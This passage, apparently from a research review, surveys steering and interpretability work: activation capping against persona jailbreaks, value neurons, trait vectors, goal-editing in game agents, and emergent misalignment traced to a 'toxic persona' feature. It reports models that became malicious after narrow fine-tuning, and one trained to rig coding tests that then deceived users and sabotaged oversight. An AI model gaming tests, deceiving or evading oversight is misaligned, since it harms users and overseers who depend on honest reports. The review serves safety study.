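Here h is the activation and v is a unit vector along the axis. In the earlier formality example, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). With a lower limit of 3, the activation (2, 1, 3) has a reading of 2, which is 1 too low, so the formula adds v once. The result is (2.6, 1.8, 3), which has a reading of 3. The formula leaves an activation with a reading of 5 unchanged.

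Capping is also harder to write into the weights than ablation because it applies only below a limit. Ablation is linear, so a fixed change to the output matrices can reproduce it. Capping would need something like an extra neuron that activates only below the limit.

In the best settings, which covered eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, capping cut harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%. It did not reduce performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers also replayed conversations that had gone wrong without any jailbreak. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's growing belief that they were discovering a new kind of mind. The capped model hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behavior.

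These are good results for such a simple intervention, but more than a quarter of the jailbreaks would still succeed. The headline figure may also be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and the limit using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they used to measure the results. The limit was close to the assistant's average reading, so capping presumably alters many ordinary replies too. None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, where holding a model near its default character seems most likely to do harm.

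### Neurons for human values

Some researchers have looked for particular human values in individual neurons, which are more local than a direction running through the whole residual stream. These researchers generally start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into four groups: openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation and self-enhancement.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, selected neurons by when they become active. They had a model answer questions about everyday dilemmas while role-playing a person described as holding either a value or its opposite. They counted a neuron as a value neuron if the share of prompts on which its total activation was positive differed by at least 3 percentage points between the two descriptions. For example, a neuron with positive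 activation on 62% of the prompts for conservation and 55% of those for its opposite would qualify. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4% of the 14,336 neurons in each layer qualified, and most of them were in the middle layers.

To strengthen a value, the researchers amplified the neurons that favored it and set any positive activation of the opposing neurons to zero. At their usual setting, they would multiply the activation of the neuron in the example by 1.14. A judge model then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the answers expressed the value. The ratings rose as the researchers edited more of the selected neurons, but editing the same number of random neurons made no substantial difference. Lowering the 3-point threshold selected more neurons and raised the ratings further, but also made the writing worse.

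Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, trained a linear probe for each of ten values. They then selected the neurons whose output vectors in the residual stream pointed most nearly along the probe's direction or against it. Their edit depends on the context. With the usual settings, it multiplies a neuron's activation by 1.9 when the neuron is pushing towards the value and by 0.1 when it is pushing against it, and leaves inactive neurons inactive. In Llama-3-8B, the edit raised the share of answers that favored achievement from 6% to 52%. Editing random neurons again had little effect.

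Both experiments show that a small set of neurons can change the values a model expresses, but they are weaker evidence that the values are stored there. Yang and colleagues fixed the number of neurons in advance, at 3% in their main experiments, so they chose the sparsity rather than discovering it. Su and colleagues measured the number, but they selected neurons that respond to an instruction to act out a value, and those may have little to do with any values the model has without such an instruction.

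### Moving one trait moves others

Yang and colleagues were mainly interested in what they call value leakage, the tendency of steering towards one value to raise others. They measured the rise in each of the other values as a fraction of its rise when it is the target. This fraction averaged 0.673 for an earlier method that adds one vector per value, and 0.402 for the neuron edit.

Part of this improvement may come from the calculation, because the neuron edit is the stronger method and this increases the denominator. For achievement, the older method gained 22 percentage points and the neuron edit 46, so the fraction would have roughly halved even if the same amount had leaked into achievement. A better sign is that the leakage moved to more closely related values. With the neuron edit, 57% to 63% of it stayed within the same one of Schwartz's four groups, compared with 21% to 34% with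 the older method. Some leakage of this kind may be appropriate, since people who value achievement often value power too.

Personality traits overlap in the same way. Blas and colleagues found that a targeted trait usually rose or fell almost in proportion to steering strength, which makes the vectors convenient controls, but the other four traits tended to move with it. Among the roughly linear trends, the average absolute correlation was 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B. No model fully reproduced how these traits correlate in people, so developers can't simply predict the side effects from human psychology.

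One way to remove the overlap between trait vectors is to make them perpendicular. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) tried this and reports a substantial loss of steering power, apparently because some of what the traits share is needed to express any of them. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness also overlap, perhaps because texts about anxious people often mention lapses of attention, but the paper reports that the side effects are predictable and that the vectors can still be combined. Predictable side effects are much less of a problem, as long as they are measured.

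Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, show how easily people can miss a side effect. They studied a technique that adds a trait vector to a model during fine-tuning on data that would teach it the trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. Developers then remove the vector after training. The table compares fine-tuning without the vector and with the largest amount of it, in both cases on data that encourages hallucination (inventing facts). Attack success is the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, that the model complied with.

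| Model | Attack success, no vector | Attack success, strongest vector | Hallucination score, strongest vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

A vector meant to limit hallucination thus had a much larger effect on refusal. This side effect was welcome, and it may have mostly undone damage caused by the training data. With sycophancy, the changes were small and inconsistent, and in Llama the attack success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run. Scores on a broad knowledge test varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs.

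One argument for conditional steering is that many side effects come from intervening unnecessarily. Capping changes an activation only when its reading is too low, and the neuron edit leaves inactive neurons alone. The argument is sensible and consistent with the results of both methods. But the neuron edit also acts on fewer neurons than the older method, so comparing the two can't show whether this or the conditionality reduced the leakage. The main evidence that capping does no damage comes from capability benchmarks. Refusal can change by tens of points while capability scores stay nearly flat, so a model's other traits need to be measured separately before concluding that capping leaves them unchanged.

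### Words and actions

Nearly all of these experiments judge a model by what it writes about itself or about a hypothetical situation. Blas and colleagues, for instance, began every open-ended answer with "I would". Like people, language models do not always do what they say they would do.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave models a persona in the prompt, then tested them with questionnaires and with tasks that measured sycophancy or risk-taking. An agreeable persona strongly raised the models' self-reported agreeableness, but their behavior on the tasks did not reliably reveal that a persona was present. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found the same gap between self-report and behavior with steering. Steering along directions for a risk-taking disposition, and for Big Five profiles, changed how the models described themselves,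 but it did not change their choices more than the control did in any of 40 combinations of method, model and task.

Directions derived from the models' own choices had the opposite effect, changing behavior but hardly affecting self-description. So steering can change what a model does, at least in these tasks, but a vector made from descriptions of a character may be the wrong tool. Developers who used such a vector to remove recklessness might get a model that describes itself as careful but still acts recklessly.

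Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, measured actions directly. The study gave a Qwen model 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help, and tested vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. The autonomy vector cut requests for help from 78% of the model's actions to 5% and raised running code from 0% to 48%.

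Changing one kind of conduct at a time was much harder. The five vectors were almost perpendicular but, as with refusal, this didn't guarantee separate effects. All five made the model ask for help less often, including the one for deference. Yap concludes that they mostly affect a single disposition, to act or to ask. This is doubtful for the persistence and risk-taking vectors, which mostly suppressed activity, because his measure of autonomy also counts a model that does nothing as autonomous. The conclusion is more convincing for the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors, which all made the model take more actions of its own.

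A probe's accuracy also doesn't guarantee that adding its vector will change the model's behavior. The risk-taking probe predicted its trait as well as the tool-use probe did, from the same layer, but adding the risk-taking vector never made the model take more risks.

Steering may also have to happen earlier to change a model's actions than to change its words. When Yap added the autonomy vector only while the model was writing, it had no detectable effect, so the choice between asking and acting had apparently been fixed while the model was reading the task. Blas and colleagues also steered only while their models were writing, and this changed the personality of the answers. The two studies used different models, and Yap's model has an unusual architecture that may carry early decisions forward. But if the same difference appears in other models, an edit that corrects how a model expresses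 itself could come too late to affect its choice of action.

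## Goals in game-playing agents

A trait shows in almost everything a model does, but a goal can lead it to act differently in different situations to reach the same outcome. A mouse looking for cheese turns left in one maze and right in another, so no single turn reveals its goal. To identify the goal, researchers have to change the situation and see which outcome the mouse still brings about. This is difficult with a language model because the possible outcomes are so varied. In a simple game, researchers can list the outcomes, change where each can be reached, and check whether an edited agent heads for a different one.

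### A mouse with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that moves a mouse through mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and an algorithm strengthens those that earn a reward. The reward here came from reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five squares at the top right, so a mouse that headed for that corner would have done almost as well as one that looked for cheese.

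To tell these goals apart, the researchers put the cheese elsewhere. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the corner, and sometimes to neither. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two places fork, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted the result with 82.4% accuracy. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and that the layout of the maze influences which one it pursues.

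They also found where the network tracks the cheese. Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each laid out like a small map of the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. Raising a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 at that layer, often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. But moving the cheese itself steered the mouse more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track it too. The edits also worked less well for targets far from the usual route to the corner.

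### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Turner, who supervised the project, describes a simpler intervention that doesn't require finding these channels. He ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. In his toy example with two activations, the values are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without, so the "cheese vector" is (1, 1).

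Both pictures show the mouse at its starting square. Subtracting the vector there just gives the activations for a maze without cheese, since (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). The experiment becomes interesting once the mouse moves, because the other activations change while the vector stays the same. The "top-right vector" came from a similar comparison between the original maze and one altered to let the mouse get further into the top right corner.

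| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No clear change | The mouse often ignores the cheese |
| Top-right | The mouse heads for the corner more often | Little change |

These effects held across 100 mazes. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, they got both effects, although they had thought the two might interfere. Subtracting a cheese vector also worked in the other networks that Langosco's group had trained, except those that never went out of their way for cheese. Nobody has explained why each vector works in only one direction, though in one of the other networks, adding the cheese vector did attract the mouse to the cheese, at least in the maze that Turner tried.

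Subtracting the cheese vector probably does not change a goal. In most of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, it had the same effect as erasing the cheese from the picture. A vector computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If subtracting the vector reduced the network's attraction to cheese in general, the position should matter less. More likely, it hides the cheese at one location, and the mouse would still go for cheese elsewhere.

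The top-right vector works in a wider range of mazes, but a commenter on Turner's post suggested that it too changes perception and not values. The two mazes used to compute it differ in whether a path leads to the far corner, so adding the vector may make the network respond as if every maze had such a path. A mouse that already favored the corner would then go there with its values unchanged. Turner says that the network "wants" something if, in some contexts, it is influenced to steer towards that thing. By that standard, the two accounts are hard to tell apart in these mazes. It would be easier if the agent could learn in some other way whether the path exists, because an agent that had only been misled would go back to its old goal.

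### The value-editing conjecture

Turner was optimistic about what he called the algebraic value editing conjecture when the cheese vector was still the only one he had. The conjecture is that equally simple vector arithmetic can deeply modify many properties that matter for alignment, without retraining. For example, developers might steer a language model with a "niceness vector" made from prompts that invite nice and not-nice replies. A teammate objected that, if the conjecture were true, the maze network should have more than one such vector. Turner agreed, looked for another as a test, and found the top-right vector.

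Much of the appeal lay in combining vectors. If each one could be added strongly or weakly, subtracted strongly or weakly, or left out, ten vectors would give 5¹⁰ settings, nearly ten million. The maze results already fell short of this, since each vector worked either when added or when subtracted, but not both.

Turner's own estimate of the chance that the method would work for something like niceness in language models fell from 60% to 35%, then rose to 65% by March 2023. He could not explain why adding activations from one situation did not break the network's computations in another. The commenter who doubted the top-right vector also expected truthfulness to be harder than most traits. Subtracting vectors for fiction and conspiracy theories might stop a model from writing either, but it could still say false things for other reasons.

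Later work on trait vectors supports the modest part of the conjecture, since adding a vector changes how language models behave. It gives less support to the word "deeply", because a vector that changes how a model describes itself may leave its actions unchanged.

### An agent whose goals could not be steered

The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to redirect an agent in a more complicated game, Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which players survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps. The author expected the game's variety to encourage long-range reasoning that could serve many goals.

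Linear probes trained on the agent's activations predicted its likely goals accurately, but probes trained on the raw observation, the information the game gives the agent, did equally well. The surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what to do next, so the probes could succeed without learning anything about the agent. This comparison alone can't establish the post's conclusion that the agent does not linearly represent these goals, because a probe on the activations has little room to do better when the observation already predicts them well. In the steering test, which is more informative, adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

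Changing the weights worked much better. The author fine-tuned copies of the agent on different rewards, one of which was given only for killing cows, and penalized changes to the weights. The author then ranked the weights by how much they had changed and copied only the most-changed ones into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the fine-tuned copy.

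This is a striking degree of localization, but it arose partly because a heavy penalty on changes encourages training to leave most weights nearly untouched. The author also had to fine-tune a copy of the network for each goal to find which weights to transplant, so the result is a compact form of retraining rather than an edit calculated from an understanding of the network. The test measured how well the agent pursued the new goal, so it doesn't show whether the old goals were still there.

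*Searching for Goals* interprets the transplanted weights as strengthening the agent's existing reflexes. Fine-tuning for coal, for instance, may just make the agent's coal-gathering habits easier to trigger. Each goal seemed to have its own set of weights, with no shared place where one could write in an arbitrary new goal. A developer could use the method to strengthen behavior the agent had learned in training, but probably not to give it a goal it had never encountered.

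### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth's best-known alignment proposal depends on such a common place. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) argues that with good enough interpretability tools, developers could "just retarget the search". By search he means a process inside the network that looks for a way to reach a goal. A satellite navigation system works like this, since it accepts any new destination without changing its maps or how it finds routes.

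For an AI system, the proposal has three steps. First, developers identify the system's own concept of what they want it to aim for, such as its user's intentions. Second, they identify its search process. Third, they rewire that process, or set its input, so that it aims at the chosen concept. If this worked, they would not have to remove every trace of a bad goal, because the search process would no longer use it.

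The proposal requires the system to have a usable concept of the target and a general planner with a separate slot for the goal. Wentworth acknowledges that either condition could fail. He also expects that developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a misaligned system had time to form. He does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence. Someone still has to choose the right target, and a slightly wrong one could be disastrous.

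Two commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* raised objections about the planner. One pointed out that no system can examine every possible plan. A network might consider only ten, and most of the work would then be in generating those ten. If it generated them using habits that suit its old goal, a network given a new goal would still be choosing among plans made for the old one. The other commenter used the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialized shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win. Someone who wanted it to maximize its number of pawns instead could keep the search, but most of the shortcuts would be useless.

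Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the destination is a helpful guide wherever the destination is. He also argued that a good planner breaks problems into smaller ones and calls itself to solve each, so it must already accept new goals constantly, and developers would only need to change the top-level goal. The first commenter agreed that a network could be built this way but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

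### Whether trained networks have a goal slot

The best evidence that networks can learn to plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in planner. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes on the raw observation, which was not the case in Craftax.

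Adding the probe vectors also changed the agent's behavior. The researchers built puzzles with a short and a long solution, and added vectors that marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent towards the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent completed 90% to 99% of puzzles by the long route when the routes were its own, and 56% to 81% when they were routes for a box. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 28% to 34% for the agent's routes and 4% to 32% for the box's.

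Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a closely related network. Certain channels store the planned moves. Weights between these channels extend a plan square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it. The researchers used this understanding to edit the weights. Multiplying the plan-extending weights by 1.4 enabled the network to solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

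Neither result is an example of retargeting the search. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route, but it still put every box on a target, and the larger level required longer plans for the same goal. One could try to send the boxes elsewhere by editing the channels that mark the targets, but as with the cheese, this might only give the network a false location for the targets.

The Sokoban network also has at least one preference with no dedicated representation. It loses a little reward with each step and generally chooses short paths, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations representing a plan do not encode its length. The network tends to choose whichever path connects a box to a target first, and short paths usually connect sooner because plans grow only a few squares at a time. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Because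 the preference is a by-product of how the planner works, a developer would not find a number that stands for "prefer short paths."

Much less is known about language models. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to recover an agent's position, the location of its goal and several of its planned moves. The agent's activations encoded more of the longer plan before it reasoned in writing, and more about the next action afterwards. Decoding the goal's location does not show whether changing that representation would send the agent somewhere else.

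In *The Plan*, his update from the end of 2025, Wentworth still aims to retarget the search, but he says it is a wide-open problem how networks represent the structure of their environment. A commenter there doubted that developers could point a search process at human values even if the model understood them.

In one sense, language models already take goals as input, since a user can type in almost any task and the model will attempt it. This suggests that much of their problem-solving ability does not depend on a particular goal. But developers worry about goals a model would pursue regardless of the prompt, and these need not work through the same mechanism. A model could plan competently for any user while a learned habit affected which plans it considered, and that habit could be spread through its weights, like the preference for short paths in Sokoban.

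## The misaligned persona feature

To test whether an edit can remove a bad disposition, researchers need models that acquired one in training rather than from an instruction in the prompt. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found an easy way to make such models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports that models trained this way sometimes write fantasies about world domination or name Hitler as their ideal dinner guest.

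Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when they trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The educational examples also contained vulnerabilities, so the code can't be the whole cause. The difference may lie in what the answers suggest about their author, since a teacher might show students a vulnerability, but only a careless or malicious assistant would give one to an unsuspecting user.

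Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect is not limited to code. For eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

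Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. The researchers scored the model's own answers, with higher scores for wrong ones, and gave it no bad answers to imitate. A score carries much less information than thousands of written examples, so they suspect that training drew on something the model already represented. Some of the resulting models produced reasoning that mentioned another identity, such as a "bad boy persona".

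### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues looked for this existing representation with a sparse autoencoder, in which each feature corresponds to a fixed direction. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, and up to 64 could be active on any one token. They trained it on the residual stream at the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, because they expected the important concepts to form while a model learns to predict text.

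They then narrowed the features down in three steps:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature, they subtracted its average activation in the original model from its average in the fine-tuned ones, and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features at the same strength, and kept the 40 that made its answers most misaligned.
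3. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, and chose the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The ten features that produced the most misalignment at that strength made up the final list.

A grader model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The limit on incoherence matters because steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction will make its writing incoherent, and a grader could misclassify some of that text as malicious.

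The researchers interpreted the ten features by examining the texts that activated each one most strongly. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Six others related to sarcasm, satire or bad advice, and the remaining three to fiction and first-person narration.

The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect on misalignment but only the tenth-largest rise in activation. The other nine features ranked between 31st and 573rd by rise in activation. How much a feature changes in training is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects misalignment, and the search could have missed important features that changed too little to rank in the top 1,000.

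### What the toxic persona feature does

Steering the original GPT-4o along the toxic persona direction made it misaligned, in the style of a comically evil character. Steering the fine-tuned models against the direction suppressed their misalignment. The feature also responded strongly to jailbreaks that have a model play an unrestrained character. When one of these jailbreaks was paired with an ordinary instruction, the feature's peak activation was higher on the jailbreak 96% of the time. When the other prompt was a different type of jailbreak, the peak was higher on the character jailbreak 93% of the time, so the feature seems to track a kind of character more than attempts to misuse the model in general.

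Among the models the researchers tested, the rise in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The result is weaker evidence because they chose the feature partly for rising in misaligned models. Mixing good and bad training data gave a better test. GPT-4o's answers became misaligned once 25% of the data was bad when the bad data was subtly wrong health advice, and once 75% was bad when it was insecure code. But the toxic persona feature had risen substantially when only 5% was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

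The feature also pointed to a problem that the standard test missed after a different kind of training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating on coding tests, such as changing a test so that faulty code would pass. The model scored 0% on the 44 prompts, yet the toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. In further tests, the cheating model was more likely to deceive users about tools it lacked and to sabotage oversight.

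However, monitoring only the toxic persona feature would miss some bad behavior. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on answers written by people sometimes produced malicious replies without much activity in that feature. Those models were also fairly incoherent, and the researchers think a different process was responsible.

### Why narrow training would raise it

Fine-tuning lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the training answers. Suppose GPT-4o gives a piece of terrible medical advice a probability of 1%, for a loss of about 4.6, but would give it 10% when playing a villain, for a loss of about 2.3. Making the model act more like a villain is then a quick way to reduce the loss, and nothing in the training limits that behavior to medicine.

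Wang and colleagues tested this by steering the original model along the toxic persona direction, without fine-tuning, and measuring the loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss on incorrect advice by strengthening this feature, even if nothing else in the model changes.

This agrees with Lu and colleagues' evidence that a base model already represents many of the characters a chat model can play. The original GPT-4o had the feature without being misaligned, so developers might do better to stop the assistant from using the persona than to erase the model's representations of such characters.

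### Ten features and many kinds of misbehavior

The results for the other nine features are evidence against the toxic persona being a single switch for misalignment. Each of these features could also steer the original model toward misalignment and the fine-tuned models away from it. Their directions were more similar than those of random features but far from identical.

The features also produced different kinds of misbehavior. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase falsehoods. The fine-tuned models also differed from one another. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Training on obviously wrong answers led to more absurd or satirical replies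 than training on subtly wrong ones. When the researchers compared how often each kind of misbehavior occurred, no fine-tuned model matched the pattern produced by any single feature.

An edit aimed only at the toxic persona could therefore remove the most exaggerated malice but leave other problems, such as a tendency to give false information, even if the overall misalignment score fell substantially.

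Two follow-ups from OpenAI in December 2025 make the single-switch picture less plausible still. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to avoid the weakness of ranking features by how much they changed. They estimated instead how much each feature contributed to a particular bad answer:

δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss on the bad answer changes with the activation. If raising the activation along d by 1 would lower the loss by 0.2, and the activation along d is 3 above average, the feature scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. A feature that could cause the answer but is no more active than usual scores zero. The formula assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in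 activation, so the researchers still had to check the best candidates by steering.

They applied this method to a model fine-tuned on wrong health information, using 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts. Of the 100 top-ranked features, more could steer misalignment than under the old ranking. The strongest was a feature for outraged, extreme political argument, which they named "provocative". Steering with it raised misalignment in an aligned model by 53%.

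In a separate experiment on a model that wrongly validated users' beliefs, the same feature ranked first and raised undesirable validation by 40%. Incendiary rhetoric and excessive agreement are very different failings, so this feature seems unlikely to be where either disposition is stored. It may represent something more general, such as a tendency to go to extremes.

### Restoring the assistant

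Training a model on bad advice makes some features less active as well as making others more active. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupre la Tour examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. Many related to answering questions or giving sensible advice. The feature that fell most, which he called the "assistant persona", is most active on the token that marks the start of an assistant's reply.

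Raising this feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. No other feature in the group realigned them without making their writing less coherent. But lowering these features in the original model could misalign it only to a limited extent. Dupre la Tour concludes that the toxic and sarcastic features drive misalignment while the assistant features protect against it.

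The result is encouraging for controlling misaligned models. But developers can suppress misalignment either by weakening a villain feature or by strengthening a helpful-adviser feature, so success with one feature doesn't show that it caused the misalignment. The toxic persona may still have been active while the misbehavior was suppressed. The same doubt applies to the brief retraining that Wang and colleagues also used to suppress the misbehavior, and to Nadaf's attempts to edit out a persona subspace.

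### The same search in four open models

Researchers outside OpenAI can't inspect GPT-4o's activations, but they have found similar features in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same subject, to rule out changes caused by training on the subject itself.

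From the features that differed most, the researchers picked about 30 per model whose descriptions seemed relevant, such as jailbreaks, manipulation and mockery. They then used these features to steer models that had trained only on good answers, and about one in five made the models misaligned. The table gives the share of misaligned answers when each model is steered with its strongest feature, and the range of that share across the three subjects after harmful fine-tuning. The steering figures include only settings with at most 10% incoherent answers, but the fine-tuning figures have no such limit.

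| Model | Strongest feature | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

The Gemma 3 feature closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona. When steered with it, the model called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical. The other models' strongest features resemble it less, and only the two Gemma models became clearly more misaligned under steering than after fine-tuning.

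The 62% figure is also the best result from many attempts. In the three smaller models, the chosen features produced an average of only 2.2% to 4.6% misaligned answers at their best settings. Random features from the same group produced 0.06% to 0.2%, so the effect is specific to the chosen features. Still, most features with a suspicious description do little. How much a feature had shifted in training did not predict how well it steered the model.

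How strongly a feature caused misalignment also did not predict how well it could suppress it. The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently realign the misaligned models across subjects. A different Gemma 2 feature, for megalomaniacal declarations, brought misalignment close to 1% in all three subjects. Raising features that training had lowered could work just as well. In Llama, a feature for statements about being an assistant cut misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%, and in Gemma 2, a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 27.5% to 1.3%.

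This mismatch matters for developers choosing what to edit. A feature that can make an aligned model misaligned is an obvious candidate, but something else may be causing the misbehavior in a model that is already misaligned. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppressing a feature works best when it acts through the same mechanism that causes the model's misbehavior.

They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and found many stories about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even after the researchers reformatted them as answers to prompts. After training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the documents, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when the source documents were random. One interpretation they offer is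 that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. If so, an edit would need to break that attachment, which may involve different weights from those that represent the persona.

### Steering toward honesty

If emergent misalignment were a single disposition, correcting one of its central symptoms might correct the rest. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested this with dishonesty. They first extracted an honesty direction from the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, using 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a vulnerability in a code review, and was told either to admit it or to deflect.

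They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and steered the fine-tuned model with the direction from the original model. Like activation capping, both of their methods change a reading only if it is on the wrong side of a threshold. One moves the reading to a fixed target, and the other reflects it across the threshold. With a threshold of 3, a full reflection turns a reading of 2 into 4.

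| | Original | Misaligned | Fixed target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| Average alignment score (out of 100) | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |
| Honesty on MASK | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

The MASK benchmark tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. By this measure, steering made the misaligned model more honest than the original, but more than half of the misaligned answers remained. A model can be both honest and malicious, for instance by openly recommending a crime. Honesty overlaps with whatever the financial training changed, but the training clearly changed more than honesty.

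Herbster and colleagues infer from the recovery in honesty that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. The recovery doesn't establish this, because the old direction would still help if it only partly aligned with the new one. Even so, a direction taken from a trusted model can remain useful after someone has fine-tuned a copy on bad data. Using it may also weaken other abilities, since steering the ordinary Llama toward the fixed target lowered its score on a broad knowledge test by about 16 points.

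### A different character or a damaged cast

All of these experiments assume that training leaves the model's characters intact and changes which of them the assistant resembles. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that training also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart and play them consistently, which the paper calls persona-model collapse.

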